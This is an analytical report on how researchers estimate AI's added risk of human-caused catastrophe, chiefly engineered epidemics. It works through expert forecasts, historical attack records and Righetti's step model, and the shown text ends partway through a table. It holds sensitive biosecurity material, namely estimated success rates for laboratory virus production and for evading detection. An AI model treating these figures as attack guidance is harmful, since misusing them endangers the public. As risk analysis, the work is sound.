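# Estimating how much AI raises the probability of human-caused catastrophe

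## What an estimate has to specify

People can cause mass harm with the help of artificial intelligence (AI), on purpose or by accident. A terrorist might use an AI model to get past a technical obstacle, or a laboratory might let a dangerous pathogen escape during an experiment that AI helped to plan. Researchers in biosecurity, forecasting and AI policy have begun to estimate how much AI adds to the probability of such events. They use the historical record, trials of people working with and without AI, models that split an attack into steps, and surveys of experts. Most of the estimates concern epidemics, and a smaller body of work deals with cyberattacks. This report covers human-caused catastrophes, meaning events of mass harm that people bring about. It excludes disasters that an AI system causes by acting on its own, which are a separate problem with separate evidence.

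The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives a typical estimate of how much AI raises the risk of catastrophe. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The institute asked experts in biology and biosecurity how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% on the assumption that AI had matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting by early 2026. To judge whether that rise is believable, readers need to know exactly which event the percentages describe and how the conditions assumed for 0.3% differ from those assumed for 1.5%.

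### Reading the two percentages

Each figure is the probability that the event happens at least once in a given year. If that probability stayed constant, 0.3% would mean one such epidemic about every 330 years on average, and 1.5% would mean one about every 67 years. The rise is 1.2 percentage points in absolute terms and fivefold in relative terms. A fivefold rise from 0.003% would add only a hundredth as much risk, so estimating the additional harm requires the absolute figure. Multiplying 1.2 percentage points by 100,000 deaths gives 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. This is a minimum because the event includes epidemics that kill far more than 100,000 people.

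People who disagree about the starting rate might still agree on the multiple, but this works only if AI multiplies the risk rather than adding a fixed amount to it. Suppose the median estimate rises from 0.3% to 1.5% with the new capability, and a sceptic puts the starting rate at 0.03%. The sceptic should expect 0.15% if the capability multiplies the risk by five, but 1.23%, about eight times as much, if it adds 1.2 percentage points. Both readings fit the two medians, so we can't tell from the medians alone which is right.

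A baseline is the probability without the AI capability in question, but a chart in the Forecasting Research Institute's memo labels the 0.3% as the "unconditional" risk. An unconditional forecast averages over every future the forecaster thinks possible, including those in which AI passes the test. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes. If she thinks a pass is 10% likely, her risk without the capability must be about 0.17%, and the capability multiplies it by nine. (She cannot consistently think a pass is more than 20% likely, because those futures alone would bring her overall risk above 0.3%.) The survey's two medians may come from different forecasters, so this calculation cannot correct the 0.3%, but it suggests that the true baseline is somewhat lower.

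The rise may also overstate the effect of the tested capability. If AI passed a hard virology test by early 2026, it is probably advancing quickly in other areas too. Those advances may account for some of the increase in a conditional forecast (a forecast that assumes something else has happened).

### From a test score to mass harm

Several things must happen between a model's test score and an epidemic. The model must be capable of the task, and it must help someone succeed who would otherwise have failed. That person must be one of the few who would attempt an attack, or be doing work from which a pathogen could escape. Their work must lead to a release, and the pathogen must then spread and kill on the stated scale. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) assigns a number to each of several steps like these and combines the numbers to reach his estimate.

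Uplift measures only how much better people do a task with AI than with the internet alone. If AI doubles the share of people who succeed and changes nothing else, the final probability doubles. But AI could also lead more people to try, and somebody who lacks materials gains little from better advice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises a roundtable of more than 50 experts, says that people also need equipment, materials and tacit knowledge (skill acquired by practice) to turn a plausible answer into a working result. It warns against overconfidence in both directions, because good output may not translate into real capability and today's bottlenecks may not last.

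The internet is also only one possible comparison. An increase measured against a world with no AI includes whatever older models already contributed, while one measured against the AI people have today includes only what the next model adds. The comparison with today's AI also goes out of date as fast as the models do. One participant at the roundtable observed that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top virologists on the virology test in April 2025. The step from 0.3% to 1.5% is therefore part of the increase if the comparison is with the internet alone, but not if it is with current AI.

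### Fixing the event

Righetti estimates that substantial AI help with laboratory work and planning would raise the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. These figures are close to the survey's 0.3% and 1.5%, but they describe a different event. Righetti's threshold is more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years, a tenth of the survey's, which makes the event more likely. However, he counts only deliberate attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people, and excluding states, larger organisations and accidents lowers the probability. The phrase "human-caused epidemic" would on its face include an accidental release. There is no reason to expect these differences to cancel, so the closeness of the two estimates is weak evidence for either.

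His figures also describe the risk before any new safeguards, meaning measures that keep AI help or dangerous materials from people who would misuse them. A developer or a government can use such an estimate to see what they would face if they did nothing more. A forecast of what will happen also depends on what they are expected to do, so it may be low because the forecaster is confident that they will act.

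All of these choices matter in a survey that was widely covered in the summer of 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 risks from AI. The team, based at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Three rounds ran from September to November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of severity from negligible to catastrophic. For the risk called "dangerous capabilities", the average probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years was 21.5% if organisations and governments added no AI-specific mitigations, and 12% if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Axios'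 *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the higher figure as a "one-in-five chance" of dangerous weapons capabilities or of mass harm that "could kill millions".

Even the lower figure is forty times 0.3%. Part of the gap is only the length of the period. If the annual probability is *p* and stays the same, the chance of at least one event in *n* years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and so p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

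A 12% chance of catastrophe over five years is equivalent to a risk of about 2.5% a year, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe for all five years is 88% and the fifth root of 0.88 is about 0.975. By the same calculation, 21.5% over five years is 4.7% a year. Dividing by the number of years is nearly right when the probability is small (12% divided by five is 2.4%) but badly wrong when it is large. A 90% chance over five years is 37% a year, but division gives 18%. A risk of 0.3% a year comes to 1.5% over five years, so a reader who loses track of the period could mistake the Forecasting Research Institute's baseline of 0.3% a year for its raised estimate of 1.5% a year.

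The formula assumes the risk is the same every year, which is doubtful for a technology that improves every few months. If the risk doubled each year, the same 12% would mean a risk of about 0.4% in the first year and 6.4% in the fifth. We can't tell from the five-year figure which assumption gives the better estimate for 2028.

Even after conversion, 2.5% is not comparable with 0.3%, because the two figures refer to different events. The severity scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm such as global democratic collapse. An epidemic that killed 200,000 people would fall short of the threshold for deaths but might well meet the financial one. The two thresholds are also far from equivalent. Righetti treats 12,000 expected deaths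 as a loss of about $100 billion, and at that rate a million deaths would correspond to over $8 trillion, roughly 80 times the financial threshold. The survey's designers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot tests because some risks already cost more than that every year. When an outcome can qualify by meeting any one of several thresholds, its probability mostly reflects the threshold that is easiest to meet, so "could kill millions" describes only one of the ways an outcome can count as catastrophic on this scale.

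The cause is broader as well, since "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from malicious people, from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones) and from malfunction. The survey's category for people who use AI to build or use weapons, "weapons & cyberattacks", fits a human-caused catastrophe better and has almost the same numbers (21.0% without further mitigations and 12% with them). But it includes autonomous weapons and malware as well as biology. The survey also asks how much harm AI will cause, so there is no baseline to subtract, whereas the 0.3% covers every human-caused epidemic, whether or not AI plays a part.

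Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Their experts are specialists in AI risk with no record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the mitigations brief, so respondents may have imagined quite different policies. The 12% is a sign that specialists take these risks seriously, but it would be a poor input for a calculation about epidemics.

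### The 2022 tournament

An earlier exercise gives a cleaner view of how thresholds and respondents affect the answer, because it put a range of biological events to the same people. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. It brought together 80 experts, 14 of them in biological risk, and 89 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. They forecast alone, then in teams, and tried to change one another's minds. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives the median answers. (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation.)

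| Event | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory escapes with at least 1,000 deaths, expected number by 2050 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Bioweapon attacks with at least 1,000 deaths, expected number by 2050 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Bioweapon attacks with at least 100,000 deaths, expected number by 2050 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity within five years, probability by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
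| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, probability by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen reduces humanity to under 5,000 people, probability by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |

The attack figures add the medians for states and for other groups. For laboratory escapes, the organisers used expected numbers because the origin of an outbreak often stays in dispute. If a panel later decides there is a 30% chance that an outbreak came from a laboratory, it counts as 0.3 of an escape.

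Superforecasters expect about a tenth as many attacks when the threshold is 100,000 deaths instead of 1,000. Their forecast of 0.19 attacks by 2050 works out to roughly 0.7% a year, more than double the median expert's 0.3% in the later survey. However, the superforecasters' figure includes attacks with non-contagious agents and excludes accidents. The 1% row (about 80 million deaths) converts to about 0.05% a year for superforecasters and 0.14% for experts.

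Experts and superforecasters gave similar estimates for laboratory escapes, but their estimates for extinction differed by a factor of a hundred. The experts' own answers are also hard to reconcile. At least half of them expected no bioweapon attack with 100,000 deaths by 2050, yet their median probability that an engineered pathogen would kill at least 80 million people by 2100 was one in ten. Perhaps they expected most of the danger to come after 2050. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their overall estimates with particular routes to disaster, or that they had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen by itself. If they were counting pathogens released by AI, part of their higher estimate covers a risk that an estimate of human-caused catastrophe should exclude.

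Most of the expected harm comes from the extreme rows. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the tournament's forecasts into one person's annual chance of dying in an engineered pandemic, which is 0.002% using the superforecasters' forecasts and 0.0075% using the experts'. Across eight billion people, that is 160,000 or 600,000 expected deaths a year. Multiplying the 0.3% baseline by its threshold of 100,000 deaths gives only 300, so counting just the threshold number of deaths leaves out nearly all the harm that the tournament's participants forecast.

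It is not yet clear which group's estimates are better. The expert sample was small, and the organisers had recruited partly among people already interested in existential risk. Only seven of the 14 experts completed the closing survey, which supplied the last two rows of the table. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by the time it was written. On those questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did.

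## Setting the starting rate from the historical record

A baseline can also come from historical counts instead of forecasters. Insurers estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires and dividing by the number of houses and years, and the same method could give a starting rate for human-caused epidemics. It works for fires because there are thousands of them. Since the Second World War, only two epidemics that killed more than 100,000 people are serious candidates for having begun with a human act, and the origin of both is disputed. The count is therefore zero, one or two, and choosing among those numbers changes the baseline about as much as experts expect AI to change it.

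### Attacks with biological agents

No confirmed deliberate attack has yet caused an epidemic on that scale, though people have tried to use disease as a weapon. For *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (1998, revised until 2001), Carus searched public sources for every 20th-century case in which someone used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent. He looked into 269 allegations and, leaving aside covert action by states, could confirm 180.

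| What the perpetrators did | Terrorists | Criminals | Other or uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired an agent and used it or tried to | 5 | 16 | 0 | 21 |
| Acquired an agent only | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Showed interest only | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Made a threat or staged a hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 | 137 |

Only one of the five terrorist groups in the top row is known to have harmed people. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious cult with a commune in Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars with bacteria that cause food poisoning, hoping to keep locals from voting in an election. About 751 people fell ill and 45 went to hospital, but nobody died. The highest death toll claimed for any of the five groups is 200 German soldiers and officials, allegedly poisoned by the Polish resistance, but Carus found no confirmation of it.

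The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, is a more worrying case because it wanted to kill on a large scale and had the money to try. Righetti puts its spending on weapons of mass destruction at about $60 million in today's money, and its members included people trained in microbiology. The cult tried to spread biological agents, but Carus found no evidence that it had produced any pathogen or toxin.

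The anthrax letters of 2001 were sent after Carus finished his catalogue. The suspected sender, Bruce Ivins, was a US Army microbiologist, so he probably had the skills that Aum lacked. But Righetti leaves the letters out of his count of epidemics because anthrax does not normally pass from person to person.

Carus concluded from his cases that biological agents are hard to use, and that some people who wanted to inflict mass casualties "lacked the capability to follow through with their plans". If he is right, lack of skill explains much of the absence of a catastrophic attack, and AI might supply that skill. The historical record can then serve as a baseline for the risk without AI help, but it offers little reassurance about the risk once AI can help.

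Even without AI, the rate may not have been steady. Of the 180 confirmed cases, 153 date from the 1990s. Most of those were anthrax hoaxes, but 19 of the 27 terrorist cases also fall in that decade. Carus read this as growing interest. The increase could partly be an effect of the search, since recent cases are easier to find. In an early version of his work, only three of 12 terrorist cases came from the 1990s, and further research raised that share.

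### Two disputed epidemics

The H1N1 type of influenza virus stopped circulating among people in 1957. In May 1977 it reappeared in north-east China, then in the Soviet Union, and soon spread around the world. It mostly affected people too young to have been exposed to it before. Influenza viruses mutate every year they circulate, yet this one was almost identical to strains from 1950. Scientists now generally assume that somebody had kept it frozen in a laboratory, according to *The Re-Emergence of H1N1 Influenza Virus in 1977*, though nobody has identified the laboratory.

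How the virus got out is less clear. Many samples were sensitive to temperature, which *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* treats as a sign of research on live vaccines (which contain a weakened virus). *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* gives a laboratory accident or an escape from a vaccine trial as the most likely origin, and either would count as human-caused here.

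*The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus*, however, calls the origin unknown and argues that the laboratory responsible would have admitted it in the decades since. That argument seems weak, because an admission would have harmed the institution. The paper also notes that one of the virus's gene segments resembled a strain from 1947, so the virus was a mixture that could have formed naturally. But a mixed ancestry does not explain the missing decades of mutation. A human origin is probable, but the epidemic still may not belong on the list, because estimates of its global death toll vary so widely that it is unclear whether the toll passed 100,000.

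COVID-19 killed millions of people, and it is still disputed whether the virus jumped to people from an animal or came out of a laboratory in Wuhan. WHO (2025) published the report of its advisory group of 27 experts, who concluded that the available evidence weighed towards an animal source. WHO's director-general still kept every hypothesis open, because China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences or details of the work and safety conditions at the Wuhan laboratories. In a 2026 comment for *Nature*, excerpted in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the 27 experts repeated that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin and that nobody can yet be certain.

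US intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19, so anyone setting a baseline will have to do so without an agreed answer. *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, from ODNI, the office that coordinates the agencies, recorded that four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards natural exposure with low confidence, and that all the agencies found both natural exposure and a laboratory origin plausible. Fortune (2025) reported that the Central Intelligence Agency now considered a laboratory origin more likely, also with low confidence, and that officials thought the question might never be resolved. The dispute is now political too. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) covered a Senate hearing at which Senator Rand Paul confronted Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious diseases institute, over the Trump administration's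 position that the virus leaked from a laboratory.

### From a count to a rate

Take the 80 years from 1946 to 2025, and suppose first that neither epidemic counts. Dividing zero events by 80 gives a risk of zero, which is plainly too low. It is more useful to ask how high the annual probability could have been before 80 quiet years became surprising. If the probability is *p* every year and the years are independent, the chance of *n* years without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives an upper bound:

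(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 80 years it gives 3.75% a year, and solving the equation exactly gives 3.7%. If the true risk had been any higher, the chance of going 80 years without a catastrophe would have been less than one in 20.

That bound is well above both the 0.3% and the 1.5% annual rates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The chance of going 80 years without a catastrophe is 79% at the lower rate and still 30% at the higher one, so the fact that none has happened is only mild evidence for the lower rate.

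A common formula for the single best estimate of the annual rate is (k + 0.5)/n, where *k* is the number of events in *n* years. The added 0.5 comes from the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption in Bayesian statistics for someone who knows very little in advance. The same prior yields a credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability if the model is right.

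| Events counted since 1946 | Best estimate, per year | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.0006% to 3.1% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% to 5.8% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 0.5% to 8.0% |

Two people who agree on every fact about attacks, and disagree only about where two viruses came from, can thus reach baselines that differ fivefold, as much as the survey's two figures do. The top row has no events, so its estimate comes entirely from the half event that the formula adds. An older rule from Laplace, (k + 1)/(n + 2), gives 1.2% for the same record.

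The count of past events can be a fraction. For illustration, suppose someone gives the 1977 influenza an even chance of being both human-caused and deadly enough to count, and COVID-19 a one-in-four chance of having come from a laboratory. The expected count is then 0.75 and the estimated rate is 1.6% a year, slightly more than the survey's figure with advanced AI. Someone sure that both epidemics belong on the list should find it hard to accept that the rate over the past 80 years was 0.3% a year, because at that rate the chance of two or more events is only about 2%.

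The disputed epidemics of 1977 and 2019 would both be accidents, so the number of epidemics caused by deliberate attacks is zero however the dispute is resolved. The dispute therefore doesn't affect an estimate of attacks alone, like Righetti's, but it greatly affects one that includes accidents. An estimate that includes accidents could instead use data on minor laboratory accidents, which are far more numerous.

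The starting rate also depends on which years are counted. Starting in 1946 leaves out 1900 to 1945, which saw the most significant use of biological weapons according to the National Defense University's *A Short History of Biological Warfare*. Frischknecht's *The History of Biological Warfare* estimates that biological warfare killed several tens of thousands of people in the last century, mainly in Japanese attacks on China during the Second World War. Those attacks killed fewer than 100,000 people, so they don't meet the survey's threshold, and a longer window only adds years without an event. With no events in 125 years, the rate is 0.4%. If the threshold is 10,000 deaths and the Japanese campaign counts as one event, the rate over the same 125 years is 1.2%. There is a case for including wartime if the forecast is meant to cover attacks by states.

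A short window has the opposite problem. Genetic engineering has changed what laboratories can do, so someone might reasonably think only the past 20 years resemble the present. The formula then gives 2.5% without COVID-19 and 7.5% with it. These rates are much higher mostly because the shorter window contains less data.

### How much the coming years can teach

It might seem that time will settle whether the risk is nearer 0.3% or 1.5%. But a year without an event is very likely under both. Its probability is 99.7% in one case and 98.5% in the other, so each quiet year favours the lower rate by a factor of 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012. Someone who begins undecided and wants odds of 20 to 1 has to multiply that factor by itself until it reaches 20:

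ln 20 / ln 1.012 ≈ 247 years

(The calculation uses the unrounded factor, 1.01218.) Ten quiet years would shift even odds only to about 1.13 to 1. The test would take 247 years, and no government will run the same AI systems for that long, so the rate would change many times before the test ended.

An epidemic would be more informative. It would favour an annual risk of 1.5% over 0.3% by five to one, and it would take 133 quiet years to favour 0.3% by as much. But people would have to agree on what caused the epidemic, and the two disputed cases give little reason to expect that. Quiet years are better at ruling out very high estimates. About 29 years without an event would favour an annual risk of 0.3% over 10% by 20 to one.

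The same arithmetic makes it hard to check a forecaster's record. Righetti cites a warning from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, that comparing predictions of rare events like bioterrorism with the past tells us little about how accurate the predictions are. A forecaster who gave a 0.3% chance for each of the past ten years and one who gave 1.5% would have almost equally good scores.

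### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

Seismologists have similarly few great earthquakes to study, so they look at how the frequency of earthquakes falls as size increases. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, applied this idea to terrorism. They estimated the probability of at least one attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 happening worldwide between 1968 and 2007. In their database of 13,274 deadly attacks, the attack on New York killed 2,749 people, and the next deadliest, a coordinated truck bombing in Iraq in 2007, killed about 500.

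The method depends on attack sizes being heavy-tailed, meaning that very large attacks are rare but far more common than a bell curve would predict. One heavy-tailed distribution is the power law, in which the probability of an attack with *x* deaths is proportional to x^(−α). For attacks with ten or more deaths, the best-fitting α is about 2.4, so the share of attacks that reach a given size falls by a factor of about 25 (10 to the power 1.4) each time the size rises tenfold. An attack with 2,749 deaths is rare under this formula, but it follows the same distribution as the smaller attacks.

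Clauset and Woodard first removed the 2001 attack from the data so that it could not influence the estimate of its own probability. They then randomly drew a sample of the same size from the remaining attacks, allowing repeats, and fitted a curve to those with ten or more deaths. From the curve they calculated the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 deaths or more. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the answers, so that the result accounted for chance in which attacks were in the record. When the curve was a power law, the chance that any one deadly attack would reach that size was about one in 37,000, which gives a 30% chance of at least one among 13,274 attacks.

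Other curves fit the data about equally well. A log-normal curve gave 11%, a stretched exponential 19%, and a power law with a flexible starting point 35%. Spread over 40 years, these estimates work out to about 0.3% to 1.1% a year. Clauset and Woodard concluded that the attack was not a statistical outlier, and the estimates support them, since even the lowest is substantial. But the estimate varies about threefold with the choice of curve, and the data don't show which curve is right.

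Extrapolating further makes the estimate less certain. Extending the same power law from 2,749 deaths to 100,000 gives roughly 0.006% a year, a fiftieth of the experts' 0.3%. This is poor evidence that the experts' estimate is too high, because an event of that size would be 200 times as deadly as the largest attack left in the data. Most of the attacks also involved explosives or guns, which kill people within reach, whereas a contagious pathogen can go on killing long after the attack. A curve fitted only to biological attacks would avoid this mismatch, but there is almost no data to fit it to. Clauset and Woodard found their method accurate to within a few per cent on simulated samples of about 100 events or more, and Carus confirmed only 21 uses or attempted uses in a century.

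Their estimates also assume that attacks are independent and that the process producing them doesn't change. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that statisticians who discussed the paper questioned this assumption and the choice of model for rare and extreme events. There is good reason to doubt the assumption, since one attack can help to start a war that produces thousands more. Deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan. But the share of attacks that killed ten or more people barely changed during that surge, and data ending in 1998 gave a similar probability for an attack on the scale of 2001. This pattern in severity had also survived the spread of suicide bombing. It seems to have been fairly stable for conventional terrorism, but Clauset and Woodard name technology among the things that could change it in the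 long run.

New technology could raise the risk of a very large attack in two ways. It might lead to more attacks of the familiar kind, which the method can account for. In the forecasts for 2012 to 2021, raising the number of deadly attacks from 400 to 2,000 a year increases the power-law estimate of the chance of another attack on the scale of 2001 from 12% to 46%. Technology might also make each attack more likely to become a very large one. This is the main worry about AI and biology, and small attacks would give little warning of it. Suppose the power-law exponent fell from 2.4 to 2.2. Among attacks with at least ten deaths, the share with at least 20 would rise only from 38% to 44%, but the share with at least 100,000 would rise more than sixfold. Detecting such a change with reasonable confidence would take around 200 attacks that each killed ten or more people, and Carus's catalogue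 contains no confirmed deaths from terrorist attacks with biological agents.

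## Breaking the event into steps

No lone attacker has ever caused an epidemic, so there are no past cases to base an estimate on. But there are statistics on how often people earn biology degrees, fail at laboratory work, get caught planning attacks and die in natural pandemics. A risk model combines such statistics by splitting the event into steps, giving each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities. Engineers developed this method for systems such as nuclear reactors, where serious accidents are rare but individual parts fail often enough for their failure rates to be measured.

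Splitting the event into steps also lets forecasters identify where AI would make a difference, which they can't do with an extrapolated curve. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* extends a curve from past biological and chemical attacks, on which an attack with ten times the deaths is about a third as likely, and assumes one attack a year. The same curve would give an attack with 100,000 deaths a probability of about 0.3% a year. That happens to match the experts' median in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, but the calculation doesn't include laboratory skill, so it can't be used to estimate how the probability would change if AI improved that skill.

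### An early chain model

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modeled whether the danger comes mainly from a few powerful actors or from many weak ones. An attacker in their model has to pass a number of independent steps between forming the intent and causing a biological event. The chance of passing each step rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve, and power follows a power law, so weak actors far outnumber strong ones. Sandberg and Nelson found that a strong actor would still be most likely to be responsible, but that weak actors can quickly become the more likely cause as the number of necessary steps falls.

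For example, suppose one strong actor has a 90% chance of passing each step, and a thousand weak actors each have a 30% chance. If there are ten steps, the strong actor has a 35% chance of completing them all, while the expected number of weak actors who complete them all is 0.006. With five steps, the strong actor's chance is 59% and the expected number of weak actors who succeed is 2.4.

AI could have a similar effect by making steps easier. Doubling the weak actors' chances at one of the ten steps would double their expected successes to 0.012, while doubling their chances at all ten would raise the figure about a thousandfold, to six. An estimate of AI's effect therefore depends heavily on how many steps AI can make easier.

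It also matters whether the obstacles are equally hard. Montague (2023) points out that Sandberg and Nelson thought one much harder step might invalidate their conclusion about who poses the greatest threat. AI that helped with everything except that step would achieve little. The experts Righetti interviewed didn't believe in a single barrier of this kind, and many described several imperfect layers of defence that each stop some attempts.

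### Six parameters and their evidence

Righetti's model, which covers deliberate epidemics with at least 10,000 deaths, has six parameters:

expected deaths per year = actors × laboratory success × operational success × intent × escalation × deaths per epidemic

The first five give the annual probability of an epidemic. Righetti estimates them for three groups: people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else.

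The number of actors has the best data behind it. American universities award about 2,600 relevant biology doctorates a year. Righetti multiplied this by 16, the number of years' worth of graduates he estimated still count after allowing for smaller past classes and outdated skills. He then assumed that 60% could afford the equipment and that the world has 3.5 times as many such people as the United States. That gives roughly 90,000, which he raised to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates. He used similar reasoning to estimate 20 million science graduates and 200 million others.

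Laboratory success is the share of each group who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered. Righetti puts it at 20% for PhDs, 1% for science graduates and 0.1% for others. The evidence for these figures is poor. Some of his interviewees thought even a PhD would struggle outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could manage with online resources. He found only one explicit earlier estimate, in which 12 experts put the chance at up to 5% for novices and 55–75% for highly skilled individuals. His own survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, implied about 1% for science graduates and 11% for PhDs. He knew of no public study measuring how novices perform in the laboratory, a gap that trials of AI assistance could fill.

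The survey also suggests that, to raise the overall success rate much, AI would have to bring success within reach of people who would otherwise give up after three to six months. The median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Respondents expected only about 15% of would-be attackers to keep going for six months, and 5% for a year, but people who persist for at least six months account for 85% of the expected successes.

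Operational success is the share of people capable of the laboratory work who would also obtain materials, escape detection and carry out a release. Righetti had to estimate it from other crimes. In a database of terrorists' attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 45% of all attempts succeeded, but only ten of the 48 attempts by individuals to obtain biological agents did. Two of 32 plots to assassinate an American president since the Second World War injured their target, whereas 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded. These rates range from 6% to 78%, so the estimate depends mostly on judgement. Righetti puts it at about two-thirds for PhDs, because they have credible reasons for doing laboratory work, and at between a quarter and a third for everyone else.

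Intent is the share of people who would put at least a month's effort into such an attack in a given year. Righetti uses 0.3 per million for PhDs, 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for others. He compared past interest in biological weapons, which suggested about 0.01 per million, with presidential assassination plots, which suggested about 0.1. Forecasters in the survey often gave much higher rates, and he treated those as an upper bound. (If people who would fail try as often as people who would succeed, his rates imply two or three serious attempts a year worldwide.)

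To estimate the chance of escalation, he multiplies a 40% chance that known virus designs could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks a suitable one, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, but he uses 20%. This estimate relies heavily on private conversations, so outsiders can't check much of it. The survey was little help because respondents split into two camps over whether a suitable design exists.

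The estimate of deaths per epidemic comes from the record of natural pandemics, with a central figure of 2.5 million and a range of 100,000 to 10 million. The average depends on how much weight is given to the worst pandemics. Most of the distributions Righetti compared have averages of 1 to 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out events with more than 100 million deaths lowers the averages to between 0.4 and 1.1 million.

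### Working the central case by hand

For PhDs without AI help, the calculation runs:

150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 ≈ 20,000 people who could carry out an attack

20,000 × 0.3 per million ≈ 0.006 attacks a year

0.006 × 0.20 ≈ 0.0012 epidemics a year, or 0.12%

Righetti's AI case assumes that AI has passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who complete the laboratory work within three months by ten percentage points. In the second, graduates using AI produce attack plans that a panel of security experts scores at seven out of nine. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study. He uses these results to set new values for laboratory success and intent. In the table, arrows point from the baseline values to those in the AI case.

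| Group | People | Laboratory success | Operational success | Intent, per million a year | Epidemics, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 | 0.12% → 0.24% |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 33% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.04% → 0.87% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 33% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.01% → 0.26% |
| All | | | | | 0.17% → 1.4% |

PhDs make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model but account for about 70% of the baseline risk. In the AI case, science graduates account for 63% of the risk. Righetti's published estimates are somewhat lower than these totals. The annual probability rises from 0.15% at baseline (90% credible interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% in the AI case (0.15% to 13%). He calculated these estimates with a simulation that drew a value for each parameter from its range and multiplied the values together, repeating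 this 100,000 times.

The operational figures must be success rates, although Righetti's summary table labels them as the share who would be "caught or stopped". Under that label, PhDs would fail most often. Elsewhere in the report he treats the same parameter as a success rate and explains that he gave PhDs a higher value because they are better placed to succeed. The label also doesn't fit his results. If 67% of PhDs and 33% of everyone else were stopped, the baseline would hardly change, but the AI case would come to 2.4%, more than double the published figure.

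A second inconsistency is that the summary table gives 33% for the two larger groups, while the detailed tables give 26%. The hand calculation with 26% gives 0.16% and 1.1%, very close to the published figures, so he probably used 26% in the simulation.

### What produces the rise

In Righetti's results, the number of people who could carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups whose members are less likely to intend an attack than the PhDs are. Changing one assumption at a time, using the values in the summary table, shows how much each contributes.

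| Change, added to those above it | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.17% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.57% |
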